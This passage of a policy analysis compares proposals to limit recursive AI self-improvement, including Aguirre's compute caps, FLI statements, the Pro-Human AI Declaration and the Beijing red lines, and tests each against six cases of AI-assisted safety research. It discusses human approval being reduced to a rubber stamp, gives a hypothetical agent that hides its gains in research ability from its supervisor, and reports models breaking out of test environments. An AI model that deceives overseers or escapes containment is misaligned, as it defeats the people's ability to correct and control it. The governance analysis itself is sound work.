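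Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three traits strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers could avoid strict liability if their system was weak, narrow or passive, if it came with strong safety guarantees, or if it used at most a tenth of the computation that the caps allow. There is no exemption for systems built for safety purposes, so a safety team would have a financial reason to build narrow tools instead of autonomous researchers.

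The essay's only direct ban on self-improvement is in a footnote. Aguirre writes there that it would be "wise to forbid AI development that is intrinsically dangerous", and one of his examples is systems "that can autonomously self-improve". The essay's key provisions don't repeat the ban. It probably covers only the last stage in a table elsewhere in the essay, in which AGI or superintelligent systems improve themselves autonomously. Aguirre considered that stage not yet possible. He lists human-led research with AI assistance, AI-generated training data and AI-built tools as earlier stages that had already begun by March 2025.

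### How AI help counts towards the cap

The rules for counting computation may restrict self-improvement more than the footnote does. In an appendix, Aguirre gives an example of how regulators could measure the computation behind an AI output. They would count every digital computation whose result could have changed the output, including the model's training and the preparation of its data. If another AI model supplied some of that data, they would count its training too, and so on back through earlier models. The count stops where "a human has provided a significant change to the input".

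Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model then prepares the data and writes the training code for a successor trained with the same amount of compute. The successor's total includes its predecessor's training, so it is 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each new model builds the next in the same way, the third reaches 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the fourth 1.2 × 10²⁷, which exceeds the cap. The cap would therefore stop a chain of AI-built models after a few generations unless people contributed substantially to each one, though Aguirre doesn't present it as a rule against self-improvement.

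AI feedback can also push a model over the compute cap. If a judge trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP marks the answers of a model trained with 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the judge's training counts toward the model's total because the marks affect the model's weights. The total is then 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the model judges its own answers, its training counts only once and the total stays near 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid separate judges, even though a separate judge is less likely to share the model's flaws.

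Read literally, the rules would count a small model as a very large one if AI agents found its training method through a search. When people discard failed training runs on their own judgment, the appendix leaves those runs out of the total for the model they keep. If agents discard them, the runs count, but a hundred runs of 10²⁰ FLOP add only 10²² FLOP. The compute used to train the agents adds far more, because it counts toward every model trained with a method they invented. If training the agents took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers would have to report a model that took 10²⁰ FLOP to train as one above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would be too large for the liability exemption. Regulators would probably want an exception for such cases.

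Human approval would not stop Aguirre's count, because a person who only approves a design does not change it. Under ControlAI's draft bill, by contrast, human approval is enough to make AI-designed research legal.

### AI tools for safety research and AI aligning AI

Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be powerful but stays under human control. People would make the important decisions, and any part that acts autonomously would come with a guarantee, consisting of a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Developers could also combine several AI components with ordinary software into a larger system that people can monitor and understand.

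He would use such tools for safety research. He proposes a large government programme for formal verification, the kind of mathematical proof about software that Miotti also wants. Such a proof could show, for example, that an off-switch works. Aguirre expects AI proof software to extend the method from short programs to much more complex ones and even to AI itself. He also proposes a national effort in which AI tools rewrite existing software so that engineers can verify its security.

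Aguirre accepts AI feedback for present models. In the essay, he describes RLHF and Constitutional AI as "working surprisingly well", although users can get around them with modest effort. He considers current models smart enough to understand what people want but not to plan elaborate deceptions. In *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, on the essay's companion site, he lists Constitutional AI among current alignment techniques and says continued safety research will be needed because he expects limits on computation to fail eventually.

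But Aguirre rejects the plan in which each generation of AI works out how to align the next, all the way to superintelligence. He grants that using AI to help align AI "sounds promising", but objects that the plan seems to assume what it is supposed to prove, because the first system's help is worth having only if that system is already aligned. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both still hoped in late 2026 that more powerful models would find out how to make later ones safer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, repeated the idea in September 2026, while also calling a race towards recursive self-improvement risky.

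Aguirre illustrates the objection with a fern that wants to control General Motors. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each step might seem to work, but in the end General Motors will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its executives and shareholders happen to care about ferns.

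Small risks also add up over a long chain. In another footnote, Aguirre points out that someone who is 97% reliable at each step of a twenty-step task completes it correctly only about half the time. By the same arithmetic, if each of twenty AI generations had a 97% chance of aligning the next, the whole chain would have about a 54% chance of success.

The fern in the analogy can't read the instructions, test the second-grader or stop the chain, but human researchers can do all of these things with early generations of AI, and Carlsmith's plan depends on it. Like MIRI's doubts about automation, the objection is therefore most convincing for later generations, whose work people might no longer be able to evaluate. Aguirre can still favour AI-written proofs because a simple program can check them, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote them. People do still have to choose the right property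 to prove.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he also said he personally believes that people won't be able to control a true superintelligence and that survival would probably depend on its being aligned. If he is right, scientists may never reach the consensus the Statement requires, that development will proceed "controllably". The essay leaves some hope for carefully constructed systems that use completely different methods and have provable safety properties. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the computer scientist Clune is more optimistic and sees an opportunity to use recursive self-improvement to make AI development safer.

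Aguirre also endorses ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, which he thinks would take even more political will than his own plan. Read broadly, *A Narrow Path*'s ban on AIs improving AIs would prohibit the AI feedback he considers useful. He comments only on the plan as a whole, so his endorsement doesn't show which reading he prefers.

### Autonomous self-improvement in the Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI publishes *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* under its own copyright and wrote its preamble. The text dates from a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The signatories agree only with "the spirit" of its principles, so its exact wording doesn't bind them.

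The clause on self-improvement, titled "No Reckless Architectures", prohibits designing AI systems to copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This is a stronger position than FLI supported in 2017, when it coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles. According to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, those principles called for safeguards on self-improving systems and did not oppose building them.

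"Autonomously" excludes research in which people direct the improvement, though the clause doesn't specify how much direction is enough. "Designed" is also hard to apply. A company may build a general coding agent for ordinary software work, and the agent may also be able to train language models, as the one Conitzer tested could. The company could argue that it never designed the agent for self-improvement, and a critic could reply that the company knew what its training would produce.

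Another clause in the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* may affect safety laboratories more. It requires that highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" be reviewed before anyone develops them, and that independent overseers have the power to prohibit them. Agents that choose and run their own alignment experiments could easily meet this description. The declaration also lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which suggests that delegating research is acceptable under proper oversight.

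The Declaration's condition for allowing superintelligence differs from the Statement's by one word. It requires scientists to agree that development "can" be safe and controllable, while the Statement uses "will". A proof that a safe method exists might therefore satisfy the Declaration, but the Statement would also require scientists to believe that developers would follow the method.

In a poll published on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 76% of respondents agreed with the clause on reckless architectures. A single question covered all four abilities, so the result doesn't show how many would oppose self-improvement by itself, let alone AI-assisted safety research.

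The institute's recommendations to governments that February included no limit on self-improvement and no cap on computation. In *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*, Bello (2026) tells the Indian hosts that many AI companies aim to automate AI research and that Claude Code writes nearly all the code for Anthropic's Claude model. Bello asks countries to demand safety guarantees from developers and to build their own capacity to test AI systems, and proposes that a planned international laboratory, a "CERN for AI", make the ability to evaluate safety a precondition for access to computing power and models. Since the summit was mainly about development and the Global South, the lack of a limit on self-improvement is weak evidence about FLI's views on a ban.

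### From a slowdown to stopping "the drive for RSI"

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) statements became more specific about self-improvement during 2026. In FLI's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026), a response to Anthropic's June essay, Aguirre welcomed the companies' recognition that "a pause or slowdown in certain developmental pathways" was crucial. He didn't name the pathways, so it's unclear whether they include automated alignment research.

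In August, FLI backed a project on how to govern self-improving systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced an initial $875,000 grant for it. According to the announcement, there was no agreement on which signals of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, wants to work with developers to write guidance that will "enable safe and secure development" as systems start to modify themselves. Her plan assumes that at least some self-improvement will go ahead under supervision.

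Seven weeks later, Brakel urged countries, on FLI's behalf, to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement", and to keep up the pressure "until the research to make it safe has been done". He cited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk.

"Limit" is weaker than "stop", and Brakel gives no starting level or target. A company that reduces the share of its code written by AI from 90% to 80% has limited AI coding, but that is probably not the limit FLI wants.

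"Use" could mean only companies employing self-improvement to build their next products, in which case a laboratory could still study it in small experiments. It could also mean running any self-improving process, even in an experiment to find out whether the process is safe. The limit would then hold back the research that is supposed to allow it to be lifted. For example, AI agents might spend a week inventing methods to keep small models honest through several rounds of self-training. This research uses self-improvement, but it might also help make self-improvement safe. Brakel's reason for the limit favours the narrower meaning, but his wording allows both.

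He is also more hopeful than Aguirre about the outcome. Research "to make it safe" implies that recursive self-improvement could become safe, while Aguirre expects it to lead to systems that nobody can control. Neither the September call nor FLI's 2024 position includes Aguirre's objection to using AI to align AI.

Brakel also wants countries to invest in hardware verification, which would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with a future deal. Hardware verification suits a cap on computation better than a limit on self-improvement, because a count of operations doesn't show whether a person or an AI system designed an experiment.

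FLI's demands were firmest in November, after Anthropic had filed to go public. Aguirre and FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, signed a statement against the company, and FLI publicised it on its website. The passage FLI quotes urges readers to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its bid for technological dominance, but contains no rule about self-improvement. In his accompanying comment, Aguirre warns against allowing AI systems to "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors". He wants Anthropic to "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

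Successor training clearly worries him, but an AI system that helps people build a successor isn't necessarily acting autonomously. FLI's web page uses the term more broadly. It cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude writes over 90% of its own code as evidence that "the recursive loop is in full swing". If AI-written code is enough to make development recursive, then stopping RSI would mean giving up coding assistants, even for safety research.

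### The six test cases

The answers for Aguirre's essay assume that the AI system doing the work already has an authority's approval, if it is strong enough to need it. A team can then use the system without seeking permission for each study.

| Test case | Aguirre's essay | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration | September 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope |
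| Study of a fixed model | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope | Permission by decision if the agents are highly autonomous, otherwise exempt by scope | Exempt by scope |
| AI feedback | Exempt by scope for weaker models, permission by decision for models with all three traits, forbidden by scope above the caps | Exempt by scope | Undecided | Undecided |
| Method search | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope | Permission by decision if the agents are highly autonomous, otherwise undecided | Undecided |
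| Successor training | Permission by decision below the caps if people direct the work, otherwise forbidden by scope | Undecided | Forbidden by scope if the AI is designed to do it autonomously, otherwise undecided | Undecided |
| Dual result | Exempt by scope | Undecided | Exempt by scope | Undecided |

The coding help falls outside even the broad meaning of RSI on FLI's November web page, because the code is not used to build a model. The September call might apply if the researcher also asked the AI system to write a script to train a more honest model.

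It is unclear whether the Declaration's clause on systems that improve themselves covers AI feedback. The judge may be a copy of the model it judges, but people choose the principles and start the training, so a developer could reasonably argue that the process isn't autonomous. The September call doesn't specify that the improvement must be autonomous. Under it, a few rounds of AI feedback might count as recursive self-improvement if each round also made the model a better judge.

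Aguirre's essay proposes no restrictions on research or publication, so the team could publish the dual result, which MIRI's draft treaty might prevent. The essay would instead let an international agency lower the caps as algorithms improve. If the new method halved the computation needed for training, the agency could halve the training cap to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other developers could then use the safety improvement without training more capable models than before. But the agency would have to act before anyone used the method to train a model at the old limit, and every reduction would also shrink the models available to alignment researchers.

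Whether the Statement prohibits successor training depends on how close the company is to superintelligence. A company whose stated goal is superintelligence may be developing it with every new model, even if it instructs the current model to make the next one safer. The company could reply that the successor will still be weaker than the best humans at many tasks. The Statement includes no test for deciding which view is correct, and the company may have already built superintelligence by the time the answer is obvious.

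## Scientists' red line against self-improvement without human approval

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed that an AI system must not be "able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers AI systems that create new ones "of similar or greater abilities". It sets no limit on computation, unlike MIRI's treaty, and it applies long before anyone comes close to superintelligence, unlike FLI's Statement. A team that uses AI to improve a model needs a human's approval and help whether it wants to make the model more honest or more powerful.

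### Who approves, and how often

The clause doesn't specify which human has to approve. MIRI's draft treaty gives that power to inspectors from two governments. Under the Beijing wording, the approver could be the engineer who runs the experiment, or even a customer who orders an AI system to build a better one. Elsewhere in the statement, the scientists want governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. Registration would help officials identify the largest projects and stop dangerous models from spreading, but it wouldn't make officials responsible for approving each improvement.

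"Explicit" rules out consent by silence. If agents train a successor over a weekend and nobody objects on Monday, nobody has explicitly approved it. But it doesn't specify whether one approval covers a single training run or a year-long project. ControlAI's draft bill at least ties approval to each "material stage" of the research, but doesn't define that term either.

A safety laboratory would probably prefer to approve whole projects, because agents that test hundreds of ideas can't wait for someone to read each one. But a researcher might approve a project to make models more honest, and the agents might then spend months on changes the researcher never imagined.

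Approval is also a weak safeguard if the AI system misleads the person who gives it. The Beijing statement partly addresses this with a separate red line on deception, which forbids any system that can consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. For example, if an agent tells its supervisor that a new model is safer but omits that it is also a much better AI researcher, the supervisor's approval is explicit but uninformed. An agent that could do this reliably would cross the deception line, but one that managed it only once might not.

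### What "assistance" adds

The Beijing red line requires human assistance as well as approval, so approval alone doesn't satisfy it. How much the assistance requirement adds depends on what counts as assistance. The working group that Conitzer describes discussed a case in which humans only supply the hardware and approve the AI's proposals, and AI does everything else. If supplying hardware counts as assistance, that arrangement complies with the red line, and so does nearly every training run, because humans almost always supply the hardware.

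If assistance means contributing to the research itself, the clause is much stricter, because a person would have to choose the data, write some of the code or make decisions about the design. In fully automated alignment research, AI could then study existing models and propose new methods, but it couldn't produce a new model as capable as the researchers' own AI without a human's contribution. Aguirre's method of counting computation has a similar condition, under which the count stops only where a human has made a significant change.

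The scientists do not specify how much of the work a human must do. In 2024 a researcher might have written most of the training code and asked a model to check it, and by 2026 the same researcher might correct two lines of code that a model wrote. The researcher assisted in both cases, so a company could satisfy the clause while its staff did less and less of the work.

### A forbidden ability or a forbidden act

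ThePhrase "able to" also leaves unclear whether the clause forbids self-improvement without a human or the ability to do it. If it forbids the ability, a system that could improve itself this way is already over the line, even if it never does.

FAR.AI, the research organisation whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting, favours the ability reading. Its announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the scientists advocate a ban on developing systems that can autonomously replicate or improve. Comparing the wording of the red lines gives the ability reading some support. The red line on power seeking forbids systems to "take actions", while those on self-improvement and cyberattacks concern what a system is able to do.

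However, the red line on deception refers to a system's "capability to cross" the other lines, which implies that a system could be capable of crossing a line without having crossed it. That would be impossible if having an ability were enough to cross a line. The statement is therefore too inconsistent to settle the matter.

If the clause forbids only the act of self-improvement without human approval, safety researchers can use very capable agents as long as a person approves and helps with any self-improvement. But if it forbids agents that are able to improve themselves without approval, getting approval for a particular experiment may not help, because the clause rules out the agents themselves.

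A developer might reply that an agent can't improve itself if it runs in a closed environment and can't start a training run until a person unlocks the chips. This argument would let a laboratory keep its agents, but only if they can't escape the environment. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

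In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of a Forum council describe a type of red line that applies even with human approval. They define unacceptable AI behaviours as actions a system must not take even when a person's request calls for them. For example, an AI agent must not spy on people through their webcams, even if doing so would help with a legitimate task.

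Russell and the other contributors list autonomous self-replication as a possible red line, but not self-improvement. They want red lines to be clear and universal, and crossing one to be obviously unacceptable. It would be hard for a ban on all self-improvement to meet the last condition, because developers use AI feedback to make ordinary chatbots safer. The Beijing scientists avoid this problem by forbidding self-improvement only when humans are not involved.

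### The six test cases

The answers below assume that the clause forbids an act and that "improve" includes making a model safer.

| Test case | With human approval and help | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope |
| Study of a fixed model | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope |
| AI feedback | Permission by decision | Forbidden by scope if a model judges its own answers, otherwise undecided |
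| Method search | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope |
| Successor training | Permission by decision | Forbidden by scope |
| Dual result | Exempt by scope | Exempt by scope |

Coding help and the study of a fixed model produce no new or improved system, so the red line doesn't require anyone to approve them. In training with AI feedback, people normally write the principles and start the training, which should count as human approval and help. This training becomes a problem only if a model starts to judge and retrain itself unprompted. If it retrains a different model without a human, whether the red line applies depends on whether the retrained model counts as a new system and is as capable as the model that judged it.

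The Beijing clause is lenient toward method search because it covers only new systems of similar or greater ability. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment ran on a leading commercial model but trained far less capable models, with at most four billion weights. The clause wouldn't restrict such experiments even if nobody supervised them, but agents would need approval to apply a successful method to the model they run on.

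Whether the clause allows a model to help train its successor depends on human involvement. A company may have its best model prepare the data and supervise the run if a person approves and helps, whether the goal is a safer successor or purely a more capable one. The clause therefore allows supervised safety research but gives it no advantage over capabilities research.

The dual result is exempt because the clause restricts what AI systems do, not what people publish. But the scientists also want measures against the spread of "the most dangerous technologies", and a government might decide that these include a method that halves the cost of training.

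The ability reading would change all six answers. If a coding assistant could train an equally capable successor by itself, the clause would ban the assistant, and a safety researcher couldn't use it for any task, even drawing a graph.

### Safety research in the Beijing and Venice statements

The Beijing scientists expected the red lines to require a lot of safety research. They wanted methods for testing whether a system might cross a line to be ready before there was any meaningful risk of that happening. They would also require developers to show that their systems won't cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

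The scientists recommend investing in "automating model evaluation with appropriate human oversight" so that tests keep up with AI development. They don't specify whether AI systems or ordinary software would do this, but an evaluation team in late 2026 would almost certainly use AI agents. Most evaluations run a finished model without changing it, so the red line on self-improvement doesn't affect them. But having an AI system fine-tune a copy of itself to find hidden skills would require human approval and help.

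The scientists also call on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. A company with a $3 billion budget would spend at least $1 billion on safety, enough to pay for about 45 million hours of work by AI agents at the $22 an hour they cost in Anthropic's experiment. The statement does not limit how much of the money may go to AI agents instead of human researchers. But the scientists recommend visiting researcher programmes, conferences and workshops, which suggests that in 2024 they mainly had human researchers in mind.

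The statement from the next dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, lists loss of human control and malicious use as the two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Fortune (2024) reports that three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, and a dozen other scientists signed it. The fear of losing control explains why the Beijing red line emphasizes human approval. It is also a reason to object to the most automated safety research, over which people would have the least control.

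Yoshua Bengio, one of the three, commented on the Beijing meeting in his own name, saying that the leading countries in AI need to collaborate to understand and reduce the risks of AGI. He didn't discuss the use of AI in research on those risks.

### The Global Call and the problem of rubber stamps

The Global Call for AI Red Lines drew support well beyond the scientists. Campaigners launched it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, and its signatories include former heads of state and experts in economics, human rights and diplomacy, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The text of the call doesn't name any particular red line.

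The news site CoinGeek reports that the campaign gives examples on its website without endorsing any of them. These include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

One of the organisers defended the red line on self-improvement in an online discussion of the call. A reader had asked why the examples left out superintelligence, doubting that bans on particular weapons or on self-replication could restrain systems that surpassed humans as far as humans surpass animals. The organiser agreed that superintelligence mattered but also wanted a red line on its precursors, and said this was the reason for the one on self-improvement.

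The reader then asked how such a red line would work in practice. AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware, run evaluations and give feedback on other models' answers. Even ordinary training could count as self-improvement. If the red line covered only fully autonomous self-improvement, a company could comply by having a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions. The reader thought this might barely slow an intelligence explosion at an aggressive company.

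How much approval slows research depends on how long the review takes compared with the rest of the work. If AI agents need 99 days to build a new model and a person spends one day reviewing the plan, the review takes up 1% of the cycle. If better agents build the model in one day, the same review takes up half of the cycle. A careful reviewer would therefore slow progress most when AI research was fastest, which is also when the company would have the strongest reason to shorten the review. A five-minute review would cause almost no delay at either speed.

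A red line that requires human approval has to specify what the reviewer must do, because otherwise approval can become a rubber stamp. That risk doesn't show that approval is useless. The Beijing clause goes slightly further by requiring assistance as well as approval, but a company that wanted to move quickly could make both superficial.

The organiser didn't specify in the reply how much autonomy the red line would allow. The Future Society, a nonprofit that helped launch the Global Call, gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London on 4 December 2025 to discuss how to define and enforce red lines. Its report on the closed-door session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, describes the same difficulty. Participants pointed out that AI systems already train and improve other AI systems. Because self-improvement is continuous, they expected any threshold to be partly arbitrary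 and therefore contentious.

The organisers also expected governments and AI companies to claim that superficial human oversight was enough to comply, on the grounds that beating China or another rival served everyone's interests. They recognised this rubber-stamp problem within three months of the launch, but the report sets no standard for adequate oversight.

A narrower proposal that gathered support in London would ban AI systems from autonomously updating their own weights in real time, so that their abilities couldn't change faster than people could monitor them. The ban would not affect most AI-assisted safety research, because developers usually change a model's weights in separate training runs. But a team testing whether a continuously learning system stays honest would have to build one, and the proposal has no exception for that experiment.

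The reader in the online discussion suggested measuring AI agents' abilities directly instead, using long practical tasks such as running a small business or managing a software project. Governments could then prohibit systems that scored above a certain level, whatever methods their developers used. Safety researchers could automate as much of their work as they liked with agents below that level, but would have no access to stronger ones.

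### Calls for limits in September 2026

Prominent figures outside AI research were also demanding red lines. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He called for international red lines and independent checks (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*).

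A week later, Türk sent a letter to countries and AI developers. In passages quoted in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), he complained that the world relied almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices. He welcomed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace AI development, but said voluntary self-regulation was far from enough. Global Issues reports that he wanted countries that host frontier AI companies to make them report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do and to require companies to check their effects on human rights.

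Türk also asked for limits on recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect describes this as a request to the companies, while Brakel says Türk urged countries to put pressure on them. Brakel adds that the limit would last until researchers had made self-improvement safe. A company would therefore have to wait for that research even if it had a willing supervisor, whereas the Beijing clause would let it begin as soon as a person agreed to help.

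On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement with 22 signatories, most of them heads of state or government. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China, where the leading AI companies are. The signatories want AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they don't mention self-improvement.

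The scientists want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also suggest exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries to a meeting when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold would not automatically trigger a ban.

None of this would prevent any of the six test cases. It could increase demand for AI-assisted safety research, because evaluators would have many more models to test. Testing before deployment might also miss self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

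Three days later, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect issued a more specific statement, which other organisations could sign. The three groups urge governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely". They object that companies currently set their own limits, measure their own systems and decide whether they have complied. They want governments to turn the companies' limits into a common threshold that an independent party can verify.

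Under the statement, an independent authority would also require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings. Safety teams do most of their work with internal systems, so these rules would apply to the agents those teams use.

### How a threshold would affect safety research

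Under a threshold, unlike a requirement for approval, AI agents could carry out safety research below the limit with nobody supervising each step. Above the limit, the work would be illegal even with a researcher's approval and help. The September statement does not yet specify what to measure, and it doesn't mention safety research. Coding help and the study of a fixed model don't improve an AI system, so they fall outside a limit on self-improvement under any ordinary reading. The other four test cases are undecided, and the answers could depend heavily on the measure.

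If governments limited the share of a company's research that AI may do, safety research could lose more of AI's help than capabilities research. For example, a company might have 800 capabilities tasks and 200 safety tasks a month, with AI doing 600 of the capabilities tasks and all the safety tasks, or 80% of the total. Under a 75% limit, the company would have to give 50 tasks back to people. All 50 could be safety tasks, in which case the safety team would lose AI's help with a quarter of its work and the capabilities team would lose none. Safety researchers would need a separate allowance to avoid this.

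A limit on how fast AI capabilities may improve would restrict AI-assisted safety projects less than the red line would. AI agents could spend months looking for ways to make models honest without counting towards the limit, because honesty training usually makes a model little or no more capable. Training a successor model would count to the extent that it was more capable than the old one. A method that improved safety and also halved the computation needed to train a model would count heavily, because the company could then make faster progress with the same chips. The team that found it might have to wait to use its safety benefits until the company had room under the limit.

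Governments could instead set the threshold at a level of ability, such as being able to do AI research without human help, which would be similar to the ability reading of the Beijing clause. A safety team would lose its most capable agents once they reached that level, even if people supervised everything they did, but it could still use weaker ones freely. That would suit Carlsmith's plan to start with work that people can check, but not his hope of building an AI that matches the best alignment researchers.

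A threshold based on the ability of a single model could also miss much of the progress. IST, which runs the FLI-funded project on governing self-improvement, expects RSI to come from small improvements that compound across models, their tools and the systems that coordinate groups of agents, rather than from one breakthrough. A laboratory could therefore become much better at automated research without training a new model, and an auditor would have to test the models and tools together to notice. A safety laboratory could then need a new audit each time it gave its agents better tools.

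The phrase "until it can be done safely" also leaves open when the limit would end. The statement's independent authority could judge whether a developer had met the safety requirements, but the statement doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to permit RSI, or whether that evidence could come from AI agents. The Global Call's deadline for an agreement was the end of 2026, and in late September AI Safety Connect and its partners were still urging governments to open negotiations.
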